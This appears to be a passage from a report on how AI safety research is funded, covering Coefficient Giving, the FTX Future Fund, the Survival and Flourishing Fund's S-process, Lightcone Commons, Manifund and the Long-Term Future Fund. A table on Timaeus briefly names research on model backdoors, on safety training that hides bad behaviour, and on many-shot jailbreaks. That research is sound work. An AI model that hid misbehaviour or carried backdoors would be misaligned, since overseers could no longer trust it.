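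Giving the shares away is better than disclosing them, because it removes the financial interest. But the announcement covers future investments, not the older Anthropic shares, and the words "by default" allow exceptions. Coefficient could also still benefit indirectly from the donated shares. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, and if the shares rose sharply in value, it could give the foundation less cash and spend the savings elsewhere. That effect is probably small, since the foundation says it could use $4bn to $5bn of new money over six years.

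Coefficient's hopes of attracting new donors may matter more than any shares it holds. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be one of two main vehicles for the new wealth. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves. Coefficient also hopes to advise those companies' shareholders, so it has reason to stay on good terms with people whose company it may want governments to restrain.

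### Safety research that AI companies pay for

A company's influence over safety research depends on how it funds it. It can choose its employees' projects and decide what they publish. It has less control over a grant to a university, and even less over a pooled fund that someone else distributes.

The UK's Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs partly with money from AI companies, is a pool of this kind. In Holman and Bruner's terms, the companies pay for extra trials without choosing who runs them. They can still influence what gets studied by choosing which pools to join. A company has a reason to support alignment research, which may make its products more reliable, but much less reason to fund a study of whether it should stop selling them. Manifund found no published breakdown of the backers' contributions, so an outsider can't tell how much money the fund would lose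 if one company left.

Company researchers have published disappointing findings, as Google DeepMind's team did about sparse autoencoders, a research method. Findings that cast doubt on a profitable product would be a harder test of a company's willingness to publish.

Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, and says that no single donor dominates its pool. Its grantees therefore have a good answer when an AI company asks who funded their criticism. But the rule excludes Anthropic employees, whose pledged shares are among the field's most promising sources of new money. It also doesn't remove every financial interest, since a donor who made a fortune from computer chips could presumably contribute, even though she too profits when AI companies grow.

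Philanthropic money can also come with ties to an AI company. Redwood Research, which Coefficient supports, investigated OpenAI's agents. The year before, Coefficient's main donors had moved their shares of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief competitor, into a nonprofit vehicle. Nothing suggests that this connection affected Redwood's findings, but a careful reader would want to know about it.

### The FTX Future Fund

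Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022. They hoped to give away at least $100m that year and perhaps as much as $1bn. By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132m, in AI safety and several other fields. Its dozens of regrantors were responsible for 168 of these awards, but only about $31m of the money.

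Roughly $32m of the fund's published grants up to August were for AI safety. They included $5m for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5m for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX also invested about $500m in Anthropic that spring, so money from the same source was supporting both an AI company and researchers who might criticise it.

On 10 November 2022 the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees lost funding they had counted on. Others had already received their grants but might have to return them, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators recover some earlier payments. The Alignment Research Center said it would give back $1.25m. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included the Centre for Effective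 Altruism, later agreed to repay about $27m.

The collapse also hurt people who had never applied to the fund. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it reconsidered its standards, because the field suddenly had much less money and many grantees were looking for new funding.

The regrantors made the fund less dependent on any one person's judgement, but it still depended on one person's money, so dozens of regrantors all lost their budgets in the same week. The field has a similar weakness now. Moskovitz's money reaches applicants through three separate funders, and a slump in AI shares would hit Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation together. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same handful of companies, whether it arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or company budgets.

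Depending on one donor can harm organisations even without a fraud or a crash. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller causes, including work on whether digital minds could have interests. Organisations in those areas had to find other donors, regardless of the quality of their work.

### Whether grantees hold back criticism

Some people in the field say that fear of losing money keeps others quiet. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of research on existential risk. They said that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising central figures in effective altruism could lose them funding, including from Open Philanthropy. They said they didn't know whether the fear was justified. Their account is good evidence that some researchers were afraid, but not that Open Philanthropy had punished anyone.

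No published survey seems to have measured how common the fear is among AI safety grantees. The rest of the case is inferred from incentives. For example, a nonprofit might get 80% of its $2m budget from one funder. If its director thinks that a critical article would raise the chance of losing that money by five percentage points, the article has an expected cost of $80,000. If the funder supplied only 20% of the budget, the expected cost would be $20,000. Either way, most of the benefit of the criticism would go to other people. The funder might welcome the article, but the director would have to risk the funding to find out.

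The Survival and Flourishing Fund's withdrawal of a grant over a researcher's public statements may make other applicants more careful about what they post. But a lack of criticism from grantees is hard to interpret. Funders choose people whose views they already find persuasive, so grantees would probably criticise them less than other researchers do, even if everyone felt free to speak. An anonymous survey could help to distinguish agreement from fear by asking current and former grantees whether they had ever withheld a criticism of a funder, and why.

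Funders also face plenty of open criticism. Scott Alexander publicly questioned Coefficient's hiring, and Muehlhauser replied. Green-Lowe published his criticism of the funders who had turned him down. When Coefficient committed $1bn in July 2026 to charities that GiveWell recommends, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* criticised the decision on the effective altruism movement's own forum. The post invited disagreement, and one commenter wanted Coefficient to fund rival evaluators as well.

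These examples show that people can criticise the largest funder in public and get a civil answer, but they reveal less about people who depend on its money. Alexander earns a living from his readers, Green-Lowe had already been refused funding, and the dispute over GiveWell was about global health. A more convincing example would be an AI safety group that got most of its income from Coefficient, publicly attacked one of the funder's major decisions, and then had its grant renewed.

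## The S-process: combining the judgements of trusted evaluators

The S-process turns several people's opinions into one set of grants without a committee vote. Such votes tend to favour projects that nobody objects to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, and Lightcone Commons uses a closely related process. Both still depend on a trust network, because funders and organisers choose the evaluators. But strangers can apply, and they may need to convince only one evaluator out of a dozen.

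The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), evaluators state how valuable further money would be to each applicant. Software then simulates what would happen if the funder delegated its decisions to the evaluators in different ways.

### How the algorithm divides the money

Evaluators draw a curve for each project showing the value of the next dollar, rather than naming a grant size. That value normally falls as the project receives more money. For example, a small charity may use its first $100,000 to pay its only researcher and spend its tenth $100,000 on a nicer office. The evaluator sets the value of the first dollar and the point at which more money would be useless.

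Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 to direct and likes two projects, A and B. She thinks A would make better use of its first dollars but B could absorb more money. She therefore values the next dollar to A at 10 − 0.05a and the next dollar to B at 6 − 0.02b, where a and b are the amounts the projects have already received, in thousands of dollars. The value she places on another dollar reaches zero at $200,000 for A and $300,000 for B.

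1. A's first dollar is worth 10 and B's is worth 6, so the money goes to A.
2. When A has $80,000, its next dollar is also worth 6. From then on both projects receive money, at a rate that keeps their next dollars equally valuable. B's curve falls more slowly, so B gets $5 for every $2 that goes to A.
3. The money runs out when A has about $114,000 and B has about $86,000. Another dollar would be worth about 4.3 to either.

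The final amounts satisfy a + b = 200 and 10 − 0.05a = 6 − 0.02b. This division does the most good by the evaluator's own values, but an equal split would do only 0.6% less good, so she need not worry about small errors in her curves.

A funder can treat the evaluators in the same way, by stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar. If the funder's trust in two evaluators followed the same two formulas, one would direct $114,000 and the other $86,000. An evaluator can't get a bigger share by exaggerating, because the algorithm compares her values only with one another, so doubling all of them changes nothing. To get a bigger share, she has to persuade the funder that her judgement is good.

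Evaluators then take turns allocating the next dollar, each giving it to the project where it would do the most good according to her own curves, given what every project has already received. One enthusiastic evaluator is therefore enough to get a project some money, even if all the others think it is worthless.

The results can look odd. Suppose a colleague puts $80,000 into A before our evaluator directs her $200,000. She then gives A about $57,000 and B about $143,000. Anyone who saw only her grants would conclude that B was her favourite.

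### Sharing the cost of a project

On Lightcone Commons, two funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets until one of them wants to stop. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) gives the example of one funder who wants a project to get $100,000 and another who wants it to get $150,000.

If the first funder has a budget of $3m and the second has $1m, they split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second funder then pays the other $50,000 alone. Although the first funder has three times the budget, each pays $75,000 in total because the second wanted the project to have more.

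The rule gives each funder a reason to hide its interest. If the larger funder had claimed not to care about the project, the smaller one would have paid the whole $150,000. By default, all the funders and evaluators on the platform can see everyone's order of priorities, so a sudden loss of interest is hard to miss. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent, but says they can't do it without being obvious. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, and in his experience the fund is unusually good at getting people not to try gaming it. A funder that understated its interest from the start would be harder to catch.

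### Speculation grants

The S-process is slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a round takes about six to eight months, which is too long for an organisation that can't pay its staff next month. A single round covers most of the year's applicants, so an organisation that misses the deadline may wait much longer.

The fund also makes speculation grants, which about 40 people, called speculators, can approve without consulting the evaluators. Each speculator has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, and the fund repays the speculators' budgets when it settles the next round. The combined budget is now about $20m, up from $4m when the programme started, according to Manifund. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the speculators, who may stay anonymous.

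Speculators also control entry to the main round. A speculation grant guarantees an applicant a place in it. Other applicants get in only if an evaluator adds their application by hand, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund says is rare. Over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received a speculation grant.

How much this disadvantages a stranger depends on how many speculators read each request. If a project would appeal to only one speculator in 20, and all 40 read the request, the chance that at least one approves it is 87%, assuming that they judge independently. If only five read it, the chance is 23%. An applicant who already knows a speculator can ask her to read the request.

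### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 2026 main round into three tracks. Six evaluators served on the main track, three on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which supports using AI to empower people with little power. Applications closed on 22 April, and the fund announced its recommendations on 30 September. By mid-October, after some revisions, it was recommending 115 grants to 114 organisations.

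| Track | Evaluators | Estimate before the round | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10m to $20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m to $4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m to $4m | $8.02m |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | none | none | $10.40m |
| Total | 12 | $14m to $28m | $63.13m |

The Freedom Track received nearly eight times the top of its estimate. Evaluators in every track could recommend any eligible application, so this more likely reflects how much the funders trusted that track's three evaluators than that half the money went to projects about freedom. Those three directed over $10m each on average, against $2.2m for each evaluator on the main track. The "Synthetic Mean Recommender" is presumably an artificial evaluator whose values average those of the real ones. If so, no particular person chose how to divide that $10.4m.

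Applicants could hardly have predicted any of this. The estimates and totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that every main round since late 2022 has exceeded its estimate. In 2025 the fund estimated $10m to $20m and recommended $34.33m, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Tallinn's share of the 2026 total is $34.10m, almost as much as the whole 2025 round, so nearly all of the growth came from Moskovitz.

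Some evaluators used their position to attract more applicants. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026) told the audience of his AI risk show before the deadline that he was a main-track evaluator and urged them to apply. He also noted the irony that some of the money for reducing the danger from AI comes from a company building it, because Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Outsiders cannot check whether the round's two anonymous evaluators had ties to the applicants they favoured.

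### Recommendations that didn't become grants

The S-process produces recommendations, and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organises the rounds, then decides whether to help carry them out. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it handles and may decline one, most likely because it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

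In 2026 SFC asked a panel of nine outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five are anonymous. SFC told evaluators and speculators how many opinions were positive and how many negative, but showed each organisation's answers only to SFC staff and the funders, so that the organisations could speak freely.

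SFC invited organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before, and it particularly values the views of groups working in the same area as the proposed grant. These groups know the subject, but they may also compete with the applicant for money, staff or influence. A negative opinion from a rival should count for less than one from a disinterested expert, but outsiders can't tell which kind SFC received because five members are unnamed.

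SFC also confused its evaluators about the panel's role. Early messages described it as a body that voted on grants and could veto them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later said this was wrong because the panel's opinions had never been binding, and that SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. In a 9 September update quoted by Manifund, Ashkie said the process had caused delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators wanted to fund.

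SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. The first rule is easy to defend, but the second is much vaguer, because an effective campaign against an AI company will inflame somebody. Manifund's account doesn't include the number or names of the blocked applications, so a reader can't tell whether SFC stopped a few reckless projects or a whole style of advocacy. SFC expects to decline more AI grants, and to consult the panel more often, if AI causes increasing chaos.

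John Wentworth was the researcher who lost his recommendation in October over his public statements. He had already received a speculation grant, but the funders refused to pay the rest. Their notice, as Manifund quotes it, doesn't identify the statements.

Wentworth no longer appears in the fund's list of 2026 recommendations. The published total fell by $1.45m in the first half of October, and his withdrawal may account for some of that. The revised list shows what the funders finally paid for, but not that they overruled a choice the S-process had produced.

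### An evaluator's complaints

In the summer, before the funders had made their decisions, one of the six main-track evaluators, whom colleagues call Zach, published *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). It criticises the process for its slow decisions, long application form and unreliable software, and for giving evaluators far too little time. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. At one stage it asked them to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. They also had to assess at least 50 applications, so 30 hours would allow at most 36 minutes for each.

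Zach thinks he didn't read any application in full. He and his colleagues often worked from AI summaries. This saves time, but if a summary leaves out the weakest part of a plan, everyone who relies on that summary will miss it.

Zach's most interesting complaint is that some evaluators' curves didn't express what they believed. One experienced evaluator's curves gave no value to any funding beyond $1.7m for any applicant. After Zach objected, the evaluator changed some of them. An evaluator from the round replied to his post that they might be the person he meant and that the limit made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post.

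Suppose an evaluator with $3m to direct makes this mistake. She values project C's first dollar at 10 and project D's at 6. She believes that C could use up to $5m and D up to $1.7m, but draws both curves as straight lines ending at $1.7m. The algorithm gives C $1.55m and D $1.45m. If she had drawn C's line correctly, ending at $5m, C would have received $2.64m and D $0.36m. By her own values, the mistake wastes about 15% of the good that her $3m could have done. Rough guesses about a curve's shape do little harm unless they badly misplace its endpoint.

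An evaluator could catch such an error by looking at the grant sizes her curves produce. That was hard in 2026, because the funders settled the total budget and each evaluator's share only at the end. Matching pledges made it harder. An applicant can ask the fund to promise, say, $2 for every $1 the applicant raises elsewhere, and the algorithm boosts such requests. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that evaluators learned the details very late, and Zach expects that several left the settings at their defaults.

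Zach also says that nobody at the fund is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Evaluators change, and by default they don't see what professional grantmakers know about an organisation. A new evaluator may therefore not know that an applicant's earlier grant produced little, even though Zhang listed poor results from an earlier grant among his reasons for refusal.

In his reply, Ashkie corrected several details. Evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but had to form opinions on only 50 and could divide the work among themselves. His team checked the software's record of every edit and found that one note had reverted to an old version and three had lost text. He defended the length of the form, saying a shorter one would attract more careless applications. One commenter, used to applications of over 100 pages for the National Institutes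 of Health, had found it easy by comparison. Ashkie added that speculators had approved over $8m in April and May, so some applicants got money quickly.

The reply doesn't address the misread curves, and its figures support the complaint about time, since the number of proposals rose by two thirds while the official workload stayed at 30 hours. Zvi, who served in the same round, thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid. He has consistently spent more than the official hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt short of time even though he already knew many of the applicants. He wrote that with more than 200 applications, the process "was clearly breaking down".

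His overall opinion was still positive. The tools had improved, the applicants were much stronger, and he would happily have given his choices far more money than the round had. Even Zach thought that the fund did much more good than harm. He guessed that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. He was guessing about decisions that nobody had made yet, but if a better process could have done the same good with two thirds of the money, the 2026 round wasted $21m.

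### Lightcone Commons

Zach ended his post with the hope that the fund's donors would move to Lightcone Commons, a new system that Oliver Habryka was about to launch. Habryka had helped build the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone Commons keeps the core of the S-process but drops many of the requirements that evaluators disliked. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise and don't have to attend meetings. They submit an order of priorities instead of a set of curves. In the example with projects A and B, the order would be to fund A alone up to $80,000 and then both together.

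The application has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting. They don't need a speculation grant. A screening team reads every application first and gives it star ratings, tags and a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. A commenter asked whether these ratings would influence funding according to the staff's own tastes, but nobody answered in the discussion. The ratings could matter a lot, because evaluators who are allowed to skip applications will probably skip those with one star.

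For urgent cases, a funder can give a chosen person a budget for immediate grants, which is a form of regranting. If that person gives a project $10,000 now, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into her budget. She can therefore fund a project early and recover the money if the evaluators agree with her.

No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant. Habryka wants people who disagree strongly to be able to share the cost of what they agree on. His organisation may refuse to process a payment, but the funder can still send the money directly. The lack of a veto protects unpopular projects from the kind of intervention SFC made in 2026, but it also removes a defence against harmful ones. If each of 15 evaluators had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a good one, the chance that at least one would recommend it would be 54%. In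 practice the risk is lower, because evaluators will skip many applications and can warn one another, but a warning can only stop a grant if the evaluator who favours it or the funder listens.

The evaluators have a strong incentive to explain themselves, because they receive 2% of whatever funders give on their recommendation. The platform takes another 3%, though large donors pay less in fees overall. At the full rates, fees on a $45m round would total $2.25m, including $900,000 for the evaluators, or an average of $60,000 each if there were 15. An evaluator who writes clearly and debates openly will probably attract more money and so earn more. But the fee also rewards her for agreeing with rich funders, so a donor who wants an honest opinion should probably ask whether she has ever recommended something her funders disliked.

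A funder can read every application and almost all of the evaluations before committing any money. Habryka advises donors who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours on this. A wealthy newcomer can therefore learn far more about how the evaluators think than she could from Coefficient's database. Evaluators choose who sees their written reasons, from nobody to everyone on the platform except the applicants. The public doesn't see them either.

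Visible priorities also make an information cascade more likely, since an evaluator who is short of time can start from a colleague's order.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15m to $25m and to announce its recommendations by about 23 October. Manifund reports that, as of 1 November, the website predicted about $45m but had published no results or list of recipients. The round seemed to be over, though, because Manifold Markets, a prediction market, announced that day that it had received $275,000 collectively from Lightcone Commons' funders. The announcement doesn't identify which funders paid or whose recommendation they followed. The organisers now aim to run a round every month.

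### What a published allocation leaves out

The table applies the five questions to the public record of both systems.

| Question | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | Lightcone Commons, first round, at 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the money? | Tallinn and Moskovitz, with a total for each | Six named funders, with amounts for two |
| Who decided? | Ten of twelve evaluators and four of nine advisers named | Fifteen named evaluators |
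| Who received how much, and for what? | A list of recipients and amounts | No list |
| Why? | Some evaluators publish their own views | Reasons shared on the platform, but not with applicants or the public |
| What came of it? | Not part of the list of grants | Too early to know |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does best on the third question. It published the track, amount and receiving charity for each 2025 grant, though it often gave the purpose only as "general support". An outsider still needed some effort to work out what kinds of work the fund had paid for. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the grants and found that about $29m of the $34.33m went to AI and $2.5m to biosecurity.

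A reader can't tell from the size of two grants which project an evaluator admired more. In the first example, A received $114,000 and B $86,000 from an evaluator who valued A's first dollar more highly. Another evaluator might value the next dollar at 6 − 0.015a for A and 10 − b/15 for B. She would divide $200,000 in exactly the same way, even though she thinks B would make much better use of its first dollars, because she also thinks B would soon have enough.

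The difference would matter to a donor with another $10,000 for the two projects. She would give about $2,900 to A and $7,100 to B if she followed the first evaluator's curves, but $8,200 to A and $1,800 to B if she followed the second's. In 2024 the fund gave such donors some guidance by publishing recommendations for further funding as well as its own grants. It could also publish the curves for the projects it funds, without the evaluators' names.

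Curves would show how much an evaluator valued a project, but not why. The fund does ask evaluators to write notes on the proposals they assess and to give applicants some feedback, so many of the reasons already exist in writing. A few evaluators also publish their views. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) used what he had learned in two rounds to describe organisations he thought worth supporting. He warned that he had not had time to investigate every promising application seriously and had relied heavily on rules of thumb. His list also includes groups that never applied to the fund. He removes any organisation that asks, so readers can't infer from a missing name that he thought the project was bad.

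## Public proposals, open regranting and peer-reviewed calls

Lightcone Commons keeps its evaluators' reasons from applicants and the public. Other funders open some stage of their process to outsiders. On Manifund, members of the public can read a proposal and object to it before anyone has given money. The Long-Term Future Fund used to explain its grants after making them. The UK's AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences run open competitions and announce the winners.

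| Design | Public before the decision | Public afterwards | Who can respond before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | The proposal, its budget and comments | Who gave how much, usually why, and the recipient's updates | Anyone |
| grantmaking.ai | Most of each application | Grants and recipients' quarterly updates | Anyone |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Almost nothing | A database entry and, until March 2024, reasons for some grants | People the managers consult |
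| Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences | The terms of the call | The winning projects | Reviewers and advisers |

### One project from proposal to final report

Each Manifund regrantor has a budget to give away at their own discretion. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's written reasons. Its staff can veto a grant, but say they defer strongly to the regrantor.

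Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, raised its first money through a proposal on Manifund. In 2023 its founders asked for six months' funding to test their approach, developmental interpretability. They named the experiments they would extend and promised that by the end they would have a clear idea of whether the approach "has legs". They raised $144,650.

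They returned in 2024 with a bigger request. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked for $670,000 to cover eight months, including $355,000 for researchers and $55,000 for computing power. They described four projects with a target conference for each, named the funders that had already provided $800,000, and acknowledged that the work might help somebody build more powerful AI.

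Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, wrote a comment in support. He praised the team and its output, but said he hadn't evaluated the research in depth and didn't understand the mathematics well enough to judge whether the approach could work. He was inclined to doubt it, because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little. But he expected Timaeus to notice if the approach failed and move on to something useful. He also disclosed that he advised the group about once a month and that its founder worked in an office run by FAR.AI, which might earn a little more rent if Timaeus grew.

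A frank private reference might contain the same information, but only one funder would hear it. Here, any donor could see that Gleave was vouching for the people and not the mathematics. He wrote that he "would not want people to defer to me on this point". A later funder would therefore have no good reason to count him as a technical endorser.

Donors gave $80,680, or 12% of the request, nearly all of it in two donations of $50,000 and $30,000. Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, then posted an update saying the group would focus on one of the four projects, finish it by the end of March 2025 and report in April. Hoogland (2026) apologized when posting the final report, which was 16 months late.

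| Project proposed in 2024 | What Timaeus reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A safety test based on a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour | Did not publish the main project, but used some of the ideas in a paper funded by the AI Security Institute |
| A way to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave | Built no detector, though someone else succeeded with a closely related method |
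| A study of why safety training may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | Published a position paper and a follow-up, and is continuing the work |
| A study of "many-shot" jailbreaks, which use long lists of examples to get around a model's safety training | Did not do it, but studied related questions elsewhere |

Readers usually learn much less than this about an abandoned project. Here they can see that Timaeus dropped the jailbreak study, and that its main project lost value because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas. Knowing this could save a researcher considering similar work months.

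The report is still the recipient's own account, and it can't be used to isolate what the $80,680 achieved. Timaeus also had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and the AI Security Institute, and probably spent much of it on the same people. Hoogland gives both a shortage of money and changes in the group's priorities as reasons for not attempting all four projects, so a reader can't tell what the group would have done with the full $670,000.

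Unsuccessful proposals can stay visible too. *Novel research agenda towards a comprehensive theory of interpretability*, by Ruthenis, raised nothing, and its page still shows its only comment, which praises his writing on LessWrong. Nobody on Manifund has to explicitly reject a proposal, so readers can't tell from the lack of funding whether regrantors studied his plan and disliked it or never opened it.

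### What regrantors take on trust

Four regrantors provided $143,200 of Timaeus's first $144,650. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training programme. Another, Ryan Kidd, runs MATS. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* treats Hubinger's connection as an advantage. Donors may know that he is an expert but not which of his former students to support, and regranting lets them use his knowledge.

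Other regrantors have been open about relying on people they know, as Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows. Thomas Larsen put $40,000 into a project after asking several people he trusted "a lot" and hearing only praise. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to a research group in Sydney and said colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion, naming one of them. Neel Nanda asked Forethought, which studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, to apply. He then gave it $200,000, and four other regrantors added $165,000.

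Statements like Becker's help other funders avoid counting one opinion twice. Larsen's comment is less useful for this because he didn't name his referees in the part that Manifund displays. Some regrantors leave no reasons there. For the eight projects that received the most funding between April 2025 and June 2026, Manifund displays reasons from 19 of 25 contributors. The largest contribution without a displayed reason was $30,000.

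The platform can also reveal referrals to funders that publish very little. In 2026 Hoogland commented on a project that JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had supported. Hoogland said that he had recommended the project to Zhang and that he had once employed the researcher. He gave three points in favour and two reservations, including that a researcher in Australia might struggle to get attention. Zhang's fund publishes no itemised list of grants, so the comment gives an unusually good view of how one of them began. It also shows how a trust network grows. Hoogland got his first funding partly because his mentor vouched for him, and three years later he was vouching for a former employee.

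Manifund wants to expand regranting because each grantmaker can see only part of the field. Its 2026 fundraising appeal argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, since almost anyone with specialist knowledge has noticed a few good projects that others missed. This is plausible, but twenty regrantors who all went through MATS would add much less than twenty with different backgrounds.

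The appeal also says that many of the best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, and asks some of them to pay for part of their own budgets now that they can afford it. Publishing the regrantor's name matters more in that case, because a reader may want to know that an AI company's employee paid for a study of a competitor. Manifund allows regrantors to have conflicts of interest if they disclose them. Regrantors can even fund their own projects, though Manifund's staff look at those grants more closely.

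This openness covers small sums. From the programme's start in 2023 to July 2026, 22 regrantors gave $5.1m through 331 grants. That total is about 3% of a single grant from Coefficient to Resolution. In the latest cycle, over the same fifteen months from April 2025, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0m. About half were for $5,000 or less, and the ten largest made up 42% of the money. Donations of all kinds on the platform came to $7.05m for about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026.

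Manifund accepts in its rules that some grants shouldn't be public and suggests taking those to other funders, naming Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund as examples. The public record of regranting therefore leaves out some sensitive projects by design, so its lack of scandals doesn't show that publicity never does harm.

### grantmaking.ai's public round

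In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, ran a funding round largely in public. Anton Makiievskyi supplied $1m for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* names the three reviewers: Kidd; Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research company Arb; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has donated more than $1.5m and leads Manifund's $500,000 Falcon Fund. Strangers could apply, but the reviewers who made the decisions were all well inside the network, having already been Manifund regrantors.

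*We're building grantmaking.ai* promised in April that all applications, reviews and funding decisions would be public, but by the time the round opened, applicants could keep certain sensitive details private. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

Before the round began, one reader warned that public reviews might let reviewers be swayed by the first few comments or by names they recognised. He suggested collecting opinions privately and then recording how they changed after discussion. The organisers replied that they had considered preventing reviewers from seeing one another's reviews and scores, but had decided against it for this round. They missed an opportunity, because private first scores would have taken very little effort to collect and would have shown how often reviewers changed their minds and whether they were copying somebody else.

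The round attracted 581 applications, according to Manifund. The organisers screened out 143, and reviewers endorsed 91. They funded 33, or just under 6% of applications, with an average grant of $30,303. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 438 applications that survived screening would have needed 73 hours. The organisers hoped to announce every decision within about two weeks of the main deadline, so the three reviewers probably didn't all read every application.

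The 33 funded projects presumably came from the 91 endorsed ones, leaving 58 that a reviewer liked but that received no money. If the round had been private, another funder could not have told these 58 from the other rejected projects. Because the applications and reviews are public, a donor can start with them. Adverse selection is still a danger, because a reviewer may have known something he couldn't write down, but the donor at least knows that an informed person supported the project.

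Recipients must post quarterly updates, which should eventually form a record like the one Timaeus left, but a more timely one. In April the organisers hoped to distribute about $1m a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective published on 14 August, they mentioned "many ideas for the future" but said their plans would take time to finalise. By November they had not announced a second round.

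### The Long-Term Future Fund's written reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund kept applications private but explained its choices publicly afterwards. In 2019 its managers voted on applications, discussed any that at least one of them favoured, and followed up with referees. They then published reports giving reasons for individual grants, sometimes at essay length. The most notorious grant, from April 2019, was $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about rational thinking to winners of mathematics olympiads, and critics could argue with the manager's published reasoning for it.

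One reader asked for a list of runners-up. One manager replied that he wasn't comfortable naming anyone without permission, but that future application forms could include a box for applicants to tick if they were happy to be named. He had also offered applicants public feedback. Others discussed whether recipients would agree to have their evaluations published if people might ridicule them in the comments. A prospective applicant argued that nobody improves without criticism. A tick-box would let each applicant decide, although people with weak applications will probably leave it blank.

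Readers could also learn from the written reports how managers think. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) published long explanations of some of its grants from the period up to April 2023, commenters discussed how to compare a proposal with other uses of the money. One commenter said he imagines a "breakeven" grant that is only just worth making. If a proposal costs three times as much, he asks whether it would do more good than three breakeven grants. An applicant could use the same test to decide how much to request.

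The reports varied a great deal in detail, but they didn't get steadily thinner. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) contains some entries of only a few sentences, including one for $44,552 to an anonymous recipient. Even a short note could be useful. Another entry explains that the managers had passed a researcher's grant to a private funder because some of his work might have fallen outside what a charity could pay for. Most databases have nowhere to record that one funder chose a grant and another paid for it.

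Writing down the reasons for grants costs little compared with the grants themselves, but it takes up a lot of time for part-time staff. Until 2024 the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5m to $6m altogether. If each explanation took two hours, the total would be 200 to 400 hours a year, or five to ten working weeks. At $100 an hour, each explanation would cost $200, less than 1% of the average grant, which was at least $25,000. But the managers mostly had other jobs, and applicants already complained of slow decisions. A list of the fund's needs from this period included a new chair, faster evaluations, more people looking at each application and better public communication, all of which required time from the same few people.

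Volume can't be the whole explanation, however. The fund published no report on its 2025 grants, although it made only 20 and explaining them would have taken about a week. The database is also missing about 123 of the fund's grants, worth $4.9m. It contains 700, whereas EA Funds' own chart shows 823. Nobody seems to have been responsible for keeping the public record complete, and the managers didn't follow through on their good intentions once their priorities changed.

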